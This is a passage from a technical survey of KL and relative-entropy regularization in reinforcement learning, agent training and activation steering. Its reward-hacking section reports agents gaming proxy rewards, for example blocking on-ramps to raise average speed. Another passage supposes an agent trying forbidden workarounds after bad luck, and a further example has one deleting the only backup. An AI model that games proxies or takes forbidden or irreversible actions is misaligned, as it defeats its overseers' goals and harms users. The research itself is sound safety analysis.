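A reference can also give too little probability to reasonable behavior. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this in simulated robots. For each situation, their reference network predicts an action as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. If the new policy has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the relative entropy is

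$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12.$$

A sensible reference would have a large standard deviation $\sigma_0$ in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. In networks trained in the usual way, $\sigma_0$ instead fell to almost zero there. Suppose the new policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean differs from the reference's by 0.5. The relative entropy is 12.5 nats if $\sigma_0$ is 0.1 and about 1,300 nats if it is 0.01. With the smaller $\sigma_0$, the penalty forces the policy to copy the reference where the reference is little more than a guess, and its gradients can become large enough to make training unstable.

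Rudner and colleagues trained policies to open a door with a simulated hand, using references that had the same mean predictions but estimated uncertainty differently. Following the mean predictions alone opened the door about 80% of the time. With uncertainty estimates from standard neural network methods, including ensembles, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, they succeeded nearly every time. Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem, because the reference also has to be less certain in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones.

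This remedy is in tension with Cohen and colleagues' result. Rudner and colleagues want a reference that spreads its probability widely in unfamiliar situations, so that the policy can explore and improve on it. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about the harm an optimizer can do with that spread-out probability. Exploration is acceptable for a robot in a simulator but often too risky for an agent whose mistakes are permanent. An imitator that asks for help can avoid both acting with false certainty and experimenting, but only if someone is available to answer.

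### References with faults of their own

Copying a reference model perfectly is undesirable if its behavior is bad. Correcting that behavior increases relative entropy just as any other change would. If the reference makes a certain mistake in 90% of its answers, reducing that to 1% requires a relative entropy of at least 2.2 nats, about 60 times that of the hundredfold increase in a serious harm described earlier.

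Park studies a related problem for companies that buy access to a model. In this account, the vendor's training fixes both the model's default recommendations and a KL budget around them, and the "behavioural feasible set" is everything within that budget. Customers can write different prompts but can't reach a recommendation outside the set. Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, tests at a food plant find contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the model has to recommend continuing or halting production.

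Park took the cases where a model usually recommended the more cautious or ethical option, then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. The pressure reversed a small Llama model's majority recommendation in 20 of 30 cases before its alignment training and in 5 of 57 after it. For two small commercial models from 2025, it did so in 15 of 60 cases for GPT-5 mini and 1 of 60 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

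The trained models were harder to move, but these results don't show that a KL budget was the reason. Park could not observe any vendor's budget, and a KL penalty in training compares two models on the same prompt, so it doesn't directly limit how far a new prompt can change the answer. The untrained Llama model was also easy to reverse because it started close to an even split, choosing the cautious option 58% of the time on average in the cases that counted. Rigidity also isn't always a fault. Many customers would be glad that neither commercial model ever reversed its recommendation in the dilemmas about physical safety or honesty.

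In Park's other experiment, a Llama model ranked five groups by priority in business decisions. Before alignment training, it put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8%. After training, the figures were 28% and 42%. If a company then fine-tunes the aligned model with a KL penalty, the penalty applies to every departure from the new priorities, whether or not the company agrees with them.

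## What changes when the model acts over many steps?

An agent that books a flight or repairs a program takes many actions, and after each one it receives something it did not write, such as a search result, an error message or a customer's reply. The silent teacher that Cohen and colleagues trained was such an agent, because another model wrote the student's lines. Developers can still use relative entropy to measure how much an agent has changed at each step. But tilting whole runs by their reward no longer always gives the right policy, and small changes at every step can add up to a large change in where the agent ends up.

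### Control as a change to passive dynamics

Jaques and colleagues took their training objective for melodies from a branch of control theory. In that field, Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, describes a system by its passive dynamics, the probabilities $p(x'\mid x)$ of moving from state $x$ to state $x'$ when nobody intervenes. These play the part of the reference model. A controller may replace them with other probabilities $u(x'\mid x)$, and at each step it pays

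$$q(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(u(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $q(x)$ is the cost of being in state $x$. Moves that were impossible stay impossible, so the controller can't jump straight to its goal. In the simplest example, heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the controller can bias a fair coin. The best bias gives heads 27% of the time. Ruling out heads would take 0.69 nats to save an expected cost of only 0.5.

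Let $v(x)$ be the lowest expected total cost from state $x$ onward. Finding $v$ usually requires a search over actions in every state. Here the best $u$ is the passive dynamics tilted by $e^{-v(x')}$, and substituting it back, with $z(x) = e^{-v(x)}$, gives

$$z(x) = e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'} p(x'\mid x)\,z(x').$$

This equation is linear in $z$, which Todorov calls the desirability of a state, so a computer can solve it for all states at once without searching over actions. Todorov used it to approximate shortest paths through a map of the internet with 190,914 nodes, about five times faster than standard dynamic programming.

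Applying the equation repeatedly shows that $z(x)$ is the average of $e^{-\text{total cost}}$ over runs of the uncontrolled system, so we can estimate it by running that system and recording the costs. *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (Kappen) independently derives a continuous version, in which the average becomes an integral over paths. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) shows that this path-integral control is a special case of KL control. It writes the whole cost as one relative entropy between distributions over trajectories, and the optimum is the uncontrolled system's distribution over trajectories, tilted by $e^{-\text{cost}}$.

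*Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) states the restriction that makes this work: anything the controller can bring about could also happen by chance, and vice versa. One consequence is that more noise lowers the penalty for control. If the noise is Gaussian, doubling its standard deviation cuts the penalty for a given push to a quarter. Another consequence is that no randomness is outside the controller's control, because it sets the probabilities of the outcomes itself. Most agents can't do that. Someone who buys a lottery ticket, for example, can't change the odds of winning.

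### Soft values for tokens and actions

For a language model, the state $s$ is everything in the context, and an action $a$ is the next token or, for an agent, a whole tool call. At the last step, the best policy is the exponential tilt, and the best attainable value of reward minus penalty is $\beta\log Z$. Call this value $V(s)$. One step earlier, the value of the next state counts as part of the reward, so the same solution applies again. Working backward in this way gives the soft value recursion:

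$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

Here $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the environment responds with $s'$. When the model only appends text, $s'$ is certain.

The three responses have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. If the last two start with the same word and $\beta = 1$, the soft value after that word is $\log\frac{0.3e + 0.1e^2}{0.4}$, or 1.36. This is higher than the reference model's average of 1.25 because the new model gives the better ending more probability. The recursion raises the word's probability from 0.40 to 0.72, which is exactly the total that the tilt over whole responses gave those two.

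*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses the recursion as a training method. At the optimum, $Q(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V(s)$, so a language model's probabilities, plus a small network for $V$, can represent the value of every token. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the method did about as well on the KL-penalized objective as PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF. A language model acting as judge preferred the method's summaries and replies more often than PPO's.

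### When luck looks like a choice

When the environment responds at random, the recursion and the tilt over whole trajectories give different answers. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions that the reference policy takes equally often. Action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives a reward of 3 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.75. Let $\beta = 1$.

Tilting trajectories multiplies the probability of each complete outcome by $e^{\text{reward}}$. The weight of A is $e$, or 2.72, and the weight of B is $\frac14 e^3 + \frac34$, or 5.77, so B has a probability of 68% under the tilted distribution. The recursion averages B's reward before exponentiating, so B's weight is $e^{0.75}$, or 2.12, and its probability is 44%.

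| Policy | Probability of B | Average reward in practice | Relative entropy of the choice (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.875 | 0 |
| From tilted trajectories | 68% | 0.830 | 0.066 |
| From the recursion | 44% | 0.891 | 0.008 |

An agent that copies its choices from the tilted trajectories earns less reward than the reference policy did before training. In the tilted distribution, lottery B wins 87% of the time and the average reward is 2.09, but the real lottery wins only 25% of the time. About 0.58 of the 0.65 nats between the tilted and reference trajectories come from changing the lottery's odds, which the agent can't do.

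Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the error in terms of values. In place of the average of $V(s')$, the tilt over trajectories uses

$$\beta\log\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')/\beta},$$

which one very good outcome can dominate even when bad outcomes are likely. An agent with these values takes extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward. The inference view that leads to them covers what the agent will observe as well as what it will do, as *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) points out.

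Levine's correction holds the environment fixed. Among the trajectory distributions that some policy could produce in the real environment, it picks the one closest to the tilted distribution in relative entropy. This leads back to the recursion with an ordinary average over $s'$. The result is still a minimum-relative-entropy change, but the minimum is over a smaller set. It is risk-neutral rather than risk-averse, since only the average reward of the lottery matters.

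Relative entropy over whole trajectories is therefore not itself the mistake. For two policies in the same environment, the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio:

$$\log\frac{P_\pi(\text{trajectory})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{trajectory})} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) defines its penalty for multi-turn training over whole trajectories, which is equivalent to penalizing the model's own choices. Problems arise only when someone minimizes over distributions that no policy can produce. If the model only appends text, a policy can produce any distribution over responses, so Korbak and colleagues could safely treat KL-penalized training as Bayesian updating on whole texts. A deterministic calculator causes no problem either, but a customer's reply does,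 because the agent can't choose it.

A KL penalty computed from the probability of a run should leave out the tool's tokens, since the model did not choose them. Notation can make this easy to miss. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025), which trains an agent to search the web, writes the probability of a run as one product, in which each step includes the model's thinking, its tool call and the tool's response. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which tests web agents in changing environments, avoids the ambiguity by applying its penalty to the distribution over actions at each step.

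*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tilts whole trajectories to steer agents whose weights developers can't access. The method runs several copies of the agent in parallel, drops the less promising ones and duplicates the rest. For simplicity, the paper treats the environment's responses as part of the policy. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting, and with enough copies it also beat ordinary reinforcement learning.

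Tilting the probabilities of chance outcomes is legitimate when failed runs can be thrown away. If an editor keeps each finished run of the lottery with probability $e^{r-3}$, about 21% survive, and their average reward really is 2.09. The earlier defense of the tilt, that it behaves like a filter on the reference model, therefore carries over to agents in a simulator. The defense fails for an agent that spends real money or sends real emails, because nobody can discard the runs that went badly. It also fails if developers train the agent to imitate the surviving runs, since the agent would then choose B 68% of the time without the filter that made B look good.

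### Bad luck and second attempts

The corrected policy has its own weakness when the environment is random. The earlier limit was for pure text, where the KL-penalized optimum can make a response at most $e^{R/\beta}$ times likelier if total rewards are between 0 and $R$. Liu (2026) notes in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* that the argument for this limit fails in random environments.

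The recursion shows why. Multiplying the ratios $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ along a trajectory gives

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\sum_t r_t - V(s_0) + \sum_t \big(\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})] - V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big]\right).$$

The last sum measures bad luck and is zero when nothing is random. Each time the environment's response is worse than expected, the limit on what the agent may do next loosens.

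For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, with $\beta = 0.1$. When an ordinary method fails, the reference policy tries a forbidden workaround once in 100,000 times. The workaround succeeds 90% of the time, and if it fails, the agent can try another that is equally rare and effective. In pure text, no sequence could become more than 22,000 times as likely. But here the sequence in which the first workaround fails and the agent tries the second becomes 57 million times as likely, going from once in 100 billion runs to about once in 1,800.

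Liu proves a weaker replacement for the lost limit. If an event has probability $p$ under the optimum, its probability under the reference policy is at least a constant times $p^{1+cH/\beta}$, where $H$ is the effective length of the task and $c$ is a fixed number. The event may therefore have been rarer under the reference policy when the task is longer relative to $\beta$. Liu also shows that some power of this order is unavoidable. Liu's goal is to find out how much logged data from the reference policy a learner needs, but the result also means that a KL penalty limits rare behavior much more loosely in agents on long tasks than in chatbots.

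### Small changes that accumulate

Suppose an automatic insulin pump draws each dose independently from a normal distribution, and a new policy lowers the average dose by a tenth of a standard deviation. The relative entropy is only 0.005 nats per dose, but it adds up to 5 nats over 1,000 doses. The patient's expected total insulin over those doses is 3.2 standard deviations below the old policy's average total, measured by the standard deviation of the total.

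The total relative entropy over a run limits how far outcomes can shift, because the relative entropy between the two policies' distributions of final states cannot exceed that total. *TeamTR* (2026), which fine-tunes a team of language-model agents one at a time, converts limits on token-level relative entropy into limits on how much the visited states can change. It uses Pinsker's inequality, under which the probability of any event can change by at most $\sqrt{k/2}$ when the relative entropy is $k$ nats. This bound is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, and it reaches 100 points at 2 nats, so it gives no guarantee from there upward.

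Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that developers should penalize changes in the states an agent visits instead of changes in its actions. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions along its runs, with each later step counting a little less:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big],$$

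where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The average of any reward under $\mu_\pi$ is the policy's average discounted reward.

They prove that a penalty on the average change in action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement, whichever f-divergence it uses and however developers scale it. In their construction, an agent leaves a good state with a small probability at each step, and the proxy reward favors leaving. If that probability doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the relative entropy is only 0.0004 nats per step spent there, but the agent's discounted time in the good state falls by a third. They choose the environment after the penalty, so they can always make the task long enough for the penalty to be negligible. The result is less of a problem for developers who know how long their tasks are and scale the penalty to match.

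### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reward *correlated* if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. An agent that controls some of the cars raises average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so the cars there wait indefinitely.

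Their main theorem gives a lower bound on true improvement:

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac1\rho\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}\right),$$

where the $\sigma$s are standard deviations under the base policy and $\chi^2$ is twice the chi-squared quantity in the earlier section on rare harms. With a correlation of 0.8 and a $\chi^2$ of 1, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation must raise the true reward by at least half of one. If it raises the proxy by only 0.6, the theorem guarantees no gain. In some environments no policy can make the right-hand side positive, even though better policies exist.

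Nobody can compute occupancy measures exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and estimate the divergence from its output. They tested several penalties with five random seeds each. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose | Tomato-watering gridworld |
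|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In the blood glucose task, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin, and a KL penalty on actions either allowed hacking or prevented improvement. Moving the same penalty from actions to occupancy closed most of the gap to training on the true reward, and replacing KL with chi-squared then added little. So relative entropy was a reasonable measure for this task, but it had been applied to the wrong distribution. The choice of divergence mattered more in the gridworld.

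These results show the penalties at their best, because each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers normally can't observe. What the penalty counts also matters. A version that counted only states, not actions, barely improved on the base policy in traffic with chi-squared, but it gave the best pandemic results with KL.

Laidlaw and colleagues also fine-tuned a chatbot, using a small reward model as the proxy and a large one as the true reward. The true reward was 16.4 before training. It fell to 9.2 after training without a penalty, but was 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a chi-squared penalty. They did not test an occupancy penalty, because for pure text the occupancy KL equals the discounted total of the action KL. Their proof requires that actions determine the next state and that only one sequence of actions leads to each state, and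 a growing text meets both conditions. They expect occupancy and action penalties to differ once developers train agents that use tools.

Whether the two differ depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the agent's whole transcript, the tools' probabilities cancel and the two are equal, however random the tools are. An occupancy penalty makes a difference only if states are coarser than transcripts, for example if a state is the contents of a disk or an account balance. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) splits an agent's relative entropy into a part for moves between states and a part for the different outputs that produce the same move. Someone has to choose the states, as with the classes of behavior discussed earlier.

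### Distance between outcomes

Even a good occupancy measure counts only how often each state occurs. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space. The reference policy compresses old files into one of two formats, with equal probability, but deletes the only backup 1 time in 1,000. A new policy that always uses the first format is 0.69 nats from the reference, whether we compare actions or final states. Another policy still uses both formats equally but deletes the backup 1 time in 50, and it is only 0.04 nats away. Neither comparison takes into account that compressed files can be restored and a deleted backup can't.

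Researchers on side effects have proposed measures that do. Laidlaw and colleagues mention impact regularization as an alternative to their own method. One version, attainable utility preservation, compares how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals after an action with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing:

$$\text{impact}(s,a) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{do nothing})\,\big|,$$

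where $Q_i$ is the value the agent could still achieve if its goal were $i$. Deleting the backup ruins every goal that needs those files, so its impact is large, while either compression format has almost none. A related approach counts the states that the agent can no longer reach.

The comparison with doing nothing also catches harms that the reference policy already causes. If the reference routinely deletes backups, an exact copy of it has zero relative entropy but a high impact. But the comparison also counts intended effects as impact. An agent that cures a patient changes what is possible afterward at least as much as one that loses a file, so developers have to set the penalty low enough for the task to be worth doing.

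Impact measures also miss much of what people want from a conservative change to a language model. A model that becomes rude or starts to flatter its users can still pursue other goals just as well, so these measures don't detect the change, whereas relative entropy reflects any change in wording. Bad medical advice has no measured impact unless the developers model what the patient will do with it. Developers also have to choose the other goals, and if none of them involves the backup, deleting it has no measured impact.

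## Can steering a model's activations be made minimal in this sense?

Developers can also change a model's behavior without training it. As a language model processes text, it represents each token by a list of several thousand numbers, the hidden state, which each layer revises. Activation steering adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to the hidden state while the model runs. To make text more positive, for example, developers can average the hidden states for positive reviews, subtract the average for negative reviews, and use a multiple of the difference as the steering vector.

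Adding a larger multiple of the steering vector has a stronger effect, but past some point the text becomes incoherent. Keeping the vector short can make steering more conservative, but vectors of equal length can change the outputs by very different amounts.

### From length to relative entropy

The simplest case is a vector $u$ added just before the output layer. That layer gives each token $i$ a score, called a logit, by taking the product of the hidden state with a fixed vector $w_i$. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. Adding $u$ changes the logit of token $i$ by $\delta_i = w_i^\top u$, so its probability goes from $p(i)$ to

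$$p_u(i) = \frac{p(i)\,e^{\delta_i}}{\sum_j p(j)\,e^{\delta_j}}.$$

This is an exponential tilt with $\delta$ as the reward. Any vector added at this point therefore makes the smallest change, measured by reverse relative entropy, that gives $\delta$ its new average, whether or not anyone wanted that average.

Taking the logarithm of $p_u(i)/p(i)$ and averaging over the new distribution gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{p_u}[\delta] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p}[e^{\delta}].$$

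Let $\delta$ have mean $m$ and variance $v$ under the reference. When $u$ is small, the first term is about $m + v$ and the second about $m + v/2$, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u\,\|\,p) \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{p}(\delta) = \tfrac12\,u^\top F u,\qquad F = \sum_i p(i)\,w_i w_i^\top - \bar w\,\bar w^\top,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of $w_i$ under $p$. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information. The forward direction has the same approximation, so the choice of direction hardly matters for small vectors.

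A steering vector that raises every logit equally doesn't change the model's output probabilities, however long the vector is. One that raises a single token's logit by 1 produces a relative entropy of about 0.11 nats if that token had a probability of 50%, but only about 0.000001 nats if it had a probability of one in a million.

For larger vectors, the approximation can be much too low or much too high. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and their logits change by 0, 1 and 2, the formula gives 0.225 nats, while the true relative entropy is 0.297. If the changes are five times as large, the formula gives 5.6 nats and the true value is only 2.2. The most worrying error is for rare tokens. Raising the logit of a one-in-a-million token by 10 increases its probability to 2.2%. The relative entropy of that change is 0.19 nats, but the formula gives 0.00005. A Fisher penalty can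 therefore protect even less against rare harms than relative entropy does.

### Choosing the direction

Developers usually steer at middle layers, so the vector passes through many more layers before it affects the output. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to this case. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the middle one, the relative entropy is about $\frac12 u^\top G u$, with $G = J^\top F J$. The vector's length would be a good measure of relative entropy if $G$ were close to a multiple of the identity matrix. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768-dimensional hidden states, even the best multiple had a relative error above 97%. For two 8-billion-parameter models with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, *FishBack* estimates that only about three to six directions account for most of the output's sensitivity.

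Once $G$ is known, a short calculation gives the least disruptive vector. Let $q$ be the direction in which a concept's score rises fastest, and require the score to rise by $\rho$. Minimizing $\frac12 u^\top G u$ subject to $q^\top u = \rho$ gives

$$u = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{-1}q}\,G^{-1}q.$$

The usual step, along $q$ itself, is optimal only if all directions affect the output equally. In practice $G$ is nearly singular, so Wang and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to it before inverting.

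They tested this on verb forms, such as changing "run" to "runs", and measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens changed. For the same change in verb form, five existing methods typically disturbed unrelated tokens 1.4 to 6.5 times as much as theirs in GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 to 3.6 times as much in the early and middle layers of the larger models. Part of this advantage came from recomputing the vector after each small step. When they kept this procedure but replaced $G$ with the identity, the median ratio was 1.3 in GPT-2 Small and 1.8 and 2.5 in the larger models. In the deepest layers tested in the larger models, the difference was not significant.

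For larger changes, the direction of relative entropy matters again. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) considers pairs of words such as "maintain" and "maintains". Ideally, steering would move probability only within such pairs. But minimizing relative entropy in the reverse direction also lowers the pairs' total probability, just as it made Red territory less likely in the Judy Benjamin problem. Suppose half the next-word probability is on such pairs, 5% of that half is on the wanted forms, and the developers want to raise that 5% to 75%. Minimizing in the reverse direction then cuts the pairs' total share from 50% to about 15%.

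Minimizing forward relative entropy avoids this effect. Park and colleagues prove that this also minimizes the change in everything else, if the concept separates cleanly from it. In their example with a 4-billion-parameter model, plain vector addition temporarily moved a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to", while the forward method moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Plain addition did well when nearly all the probability was already on paired words.

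A small change in the outputs can still come from an unusual internal state. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line steering with two alternatives, one based on naturally occurring activations and the other on naturally occurring outputs. Its experiments suggest that the two alternatives resemble each other much more than either resembles straight-line steering, so keeping activations natural and keeping outputs natural may often require similar steering.

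### Minimally invasive steering

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fisher formula as a penalty. Its method, MISVO, searches for a good response to one prompt at a time by adding a separate vector $u_t$ at each position $t$, just before the output layer. It starts from the usual KL-penalized objective, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The ideal solution is the exponential tilt over whole responses, but steering generally can't reach it because $u_t$ doesn't depend on what the model has written before position $t$.

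The gradient of the KL term has two parts. Changing $u_t$ alters the distribution of the next token, and it also alters the text that later tokens follow. The second part is noisy when estimated from samples, so Entesari and colleagues replace the KL term with

$$\frac12\sum_t u_t^\top \bar F_t\,u_t,$$

where $\bar F_t$ is the Fisher matrix at position $t$, averaged over text written by the reference model. They estimate it once and then keep it frozen.

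MISVO starts with all vectors at zero and samples a batch of responses, which it also uses to estimate $\bar F_t$. It compares each response's reward with the average of the others. It then adjusts the vectors to make the tokens of above-average responses more likely, and subtracts a multiple of $\lambda\bar F_t u_t$. It repeats this for several rounds and returns the best response from any round.

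Entesari and colleagues prove a limit on how far the frozen gradient $\bar F_t u_t$ can be from the true gradient of the KL term. With $B$ for the largest factor by which the output layer can stretch a vector, and $V$ for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the error is at most

$$3B^3\|u_t\|^2 + \sqrt V\,B^3\,\|u_t\|\sum_{\tau<t}\|u_\tau\| + B^3\sum_{\tau>t}\|u_\tau\|^2.$$

The first term accounts for the change in the Fisher matrix as $u_t$ grows, the second for the use of text from the reference model, and the third for the neglected effect on later tokens. All three are quadratic in the vectors, while the gradient is linear, so the approximation becomes accurate as the vectors shrink.

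The vectors in the experiments were far too long for this bound to be informative. The frozen gradient's length is at most $B^2\|u_t\|$, so the first error term alone is larger than the gradient once $\|u_t\|$ is above $1/(3B)$. In one test the vectors had a combined length of about 340 over at most 512 positions, which gives a root-mean-square length of at least 15 per position. At that length the bound would be informative only if $B$ were below about 0.02, which is unrealistically small for a language model.

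The main experiments tested four models on 500 prompts from a dataset of human preferences, and a small reward model scored the responses. Three of the models were also given 120 programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. Each method could generate 256 responses per prompt for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones. AISP, an earlier steering method derived from optimal control, tries random vectors and gives more weight to those that earn more reward.

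| Model | Reward, best-of-n | Reward, AISP | Reward, MISVO | Tests passed, best-of-n | Tests passed, AISP | Tests passed, MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 (1.2B) | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | – | – | – |

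Entesari and colleagues count MISVO as best in six of the seven settings, although in one of those six it ties with best-of-n. MISVO took about twice as long per prompt as best-of-n on the two smaller models and used about three times as much memory.

### How minimal is it?

On 100 of the preference prompts, Entesari and colleagues also measured relative entropy with the smallest model. The rewards are for the best response found, and the other figures are for the final vectors:

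| Method | Reward | Combined length of vectors | Relative entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO (Fisher penalty) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | – | – |
| Steering with a direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Steering with a length penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |

The Fisher penalty cut relative entropy by 71% compared with no penalty, without lowering the reward. It also made the vectors 28% shorter. If relative entropy grew as the square of length, shortening alone would have cut it by about 49%, so the penalty probably also turned the vectors toward less disruptive directions.

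The comparison with the length penalty is less informative because that penalty was so strong that the model hardly changed. A weaker one might have reached a similar reward at a similar relative entropy. With 256 attempts per prompt, a model this close to the reference should score about as well as best-of-256, but this one scored half a point lower. Differences of that size may therefore have causes other than the penalty, such as chance. MISVO's advantage over best-of-n is better supported, since it also appears in the larger experiment.

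The direct KL penalty is the most puzzling case, because it led to more than twice as much relative entropy as its approximation did. Entesari and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the noisy part of the gradient is a plausible one. In a separate test on 500 prompts, they made the Fisher penalty more exact in two stages, first by using text from the steered model and then by also using that model's probabilities. The reward fell from 9.26 to 9.06 and then to 8.92, while a KL penalty scored 8.35. This was a single run, but it provides no evidence that MISVO does well because its penalty closely tracks relative entropy.

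MISVO's relative entropy of 47.5 nats is also large compared with that of best-of-n sampling. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of 256 responses has a relative entropy of at most 4.5 nats. MISVO therefore gained 0.7 points of reward over best-of-256 with roughly ten times the relative entropy, not counting its own selection of the best response. It is minimally invasive compared with other ways of steering, but not compared with choosing among the reference model's responses.

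That comparison is rough because, as Entesari and colleagues acknowledge, they measured the 47.5 nats on text generated by the reference model, while sequence-level KL requires text generated by the steered one. They also note that, for the preference prompts, they used the same reward model to guide the search and score the result, so a higher score might partly reflect responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

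### Relative entropy as a limit on strength

Developers can also use relative entropy to set the strength of a steering vector whose direction they have already chosen. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) steer agents with vectors derived from the agents' past successes and failures. They choose the largest strength on a list that keeps the forward relative entropy of the next token below a threshold. In simulated household tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 57% of the time with this method and 40% without it. In a shopping task, the method raised the average reward from 46 to 48, while a standard steering vector lowered it to 21. But the standard method also used one vector for every task instead of choosing vectors from similar past tasks, so these results don't isolate the effect of the threshold.

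*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) calculates the steering strength with a formula instead of searching for it. Its steering vector moves a model from wordy toward concise reasoning. The formula gives the largest multiple of the vector that should keep forward relative entropy at or below 0.001 nats per token, based on how sensitive the logits are to the vector and how quickly that sensitivity changes. On a set of school mathematics problems, steering shortened an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 67% and slightly raised its accuracy.

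The formula guarantees less than it appears to. Azizi and colleagues estimate sensitivity by the median over 50 hidden states, so about half of those states are more sensitive than the formula assumes. Also, 0.001 nats per token can add up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. A forward total of 1 nat is enough to raise the frequency of a kind of response from 10% to 76%. This may explain how length can change so much under such a low limit.

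Applying the same strength at every step can also add more relative entropy than necessary. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which start from corrupted text and refine all positions together over many steps. Suppose one unit of strength at step $t$ increases the desired attribute by $s_t$, and a strength of $\alpha_t$ adds $\frac12 c_t\alpha_t^2$ nats. The strengths that achieve a given total increase with the least relative entropy are then proportional to $s_t/c_t$. For example, if two steps have equal $c_t$ but $s_t$ values of 3 and 1, these strengths achieve the same total increase as equal strengths with 20% less relative entropy.

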